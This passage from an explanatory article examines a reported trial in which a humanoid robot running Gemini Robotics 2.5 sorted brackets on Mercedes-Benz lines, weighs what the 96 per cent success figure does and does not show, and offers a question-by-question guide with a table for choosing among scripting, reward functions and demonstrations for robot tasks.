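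In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, had sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. The robot picked the brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 per cent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One model kept track of the job while a vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance markedly and that little of it was lost on the real line, the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报 reported.

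This is good evidence that a learned policy can do useful work outside a laboratory, but weak evidence about whether a factory should buy one. 凤凰网科技 points out that Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. If 48 of 50 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 86 to 99 per cent. With the same proportion of successes in 5,000 attempts, it would be between 95.4 and 96.5 per cent.

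The published figure also doesn't show what counts as one success, how often a person had to help, or whether the robot detected its own mistakes. If one success is a single bracket, a set of ten will be right only 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰). If a robot drops a bracket and stops, a worker loses half a minute, but if it puts the wrong bracket in the container, the mistake may stop the line later. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 brackets a day for 250 days a year and each failure costs $5. At a 96 per cent success rate, failures cost $50,000 a year, more than the reward function or the teacher cost for 48 variants in the example above. At 99.8 per cent, they cost $2,500.

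The figure also applies to only one job. In Google DeepMind's laboratory tests, the same model closed the lid of a toolbox 93 per cent of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75 per cent of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 per cent of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous model had never managed the lid or the dustpan, so progress is fast, but a buyer should ask for results on the task they need done. The reports don't mention a scripted robot doing the same sorting. A machine with a shaped feeder for each bracket might be faster and more reliable, but someone would have to rebuild it whenever the brackets changed.

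### Questions to ask, in order

The comparisons suggest asking the following questions about a task.

1. **Can engineers remove the variation, or list what remains?** If so, write a script. It is the cheapest route for a few variants and the easiest to repair.
2. **Can a program measure success reliably?** If not, skip the next question.
3. **Can the robot fail thousands of times at little cost?** This usually means that engineers can simulate the task well. If so, use a reward, unless there are so few variants that demonstrations would cost less.
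4. **Can a person demonstrate the task through the robot, or at least recognise a good attempt?** If so, teach it. If a program can also measure success, let the robot practise afterwards.
5. **Do the answers differ between parts of the task?** If so, divide it where the robot can safely pause, and ask the questions again for each part.

| | Welding a known seam | Laundry | Walking on rubble | Inserting a plug |
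|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers remove or list the variation? | Yes | No | No | Yes for one connector, less so for fifty |
| Can a program measure success? | Yes, by inspecting the weld | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Can the robot fail cheaply? | Not on real parts | Yes, but slowly | Yes, in simulation | Increasingly, in simulation |
| Can a person demonstrate it? | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Best choice | Script | Teacher, then practice | Reward | Script for one; demonstrations and a reward for many |

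A script is enough for welding, so there is no need to consider a reward function or a teacher. The script doesn't have to fix every motor command in advance. It can use feedback, which Gammelli and colleagues note welding robots often need to be precise enough.

Laundry does badly on the first two questions, but people can easily demonstrate it. A bad fold does almost no harm, so a robot that misfolds one shirt in 25 may be acceptable at home, although the same error rate could be ruinous on a production line. A coding agent can already fold some clothes, but slowly and at a price per towel that few households would pay.

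A reward function suits a legged robot walking on rubble. Every footstep is different and no person can supply the leg movements, but a simulator can generate as many heaps of stones as training needs, and a program can easily detect a fall. Demonstrations become useful only if the owner cares how the walk looks. If the robot also has to open a door on the way, the fifth question applies, and the robot may need a teacher for that part.

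For inserting a plug, the choice depends on the number of connectors and how precisely the factory can position the socket. One connector in a good clamp needs only a scripted spiral search. With many connectors in uncertain positions, a script can still bring the plug to within a few millimetres of the socket, and a policy that starts from 20 or 30 demonstrations and then practises can insert it. If Zhang and colleagues' policy works on a real arm, the demonstrations may become unnecessary here too.
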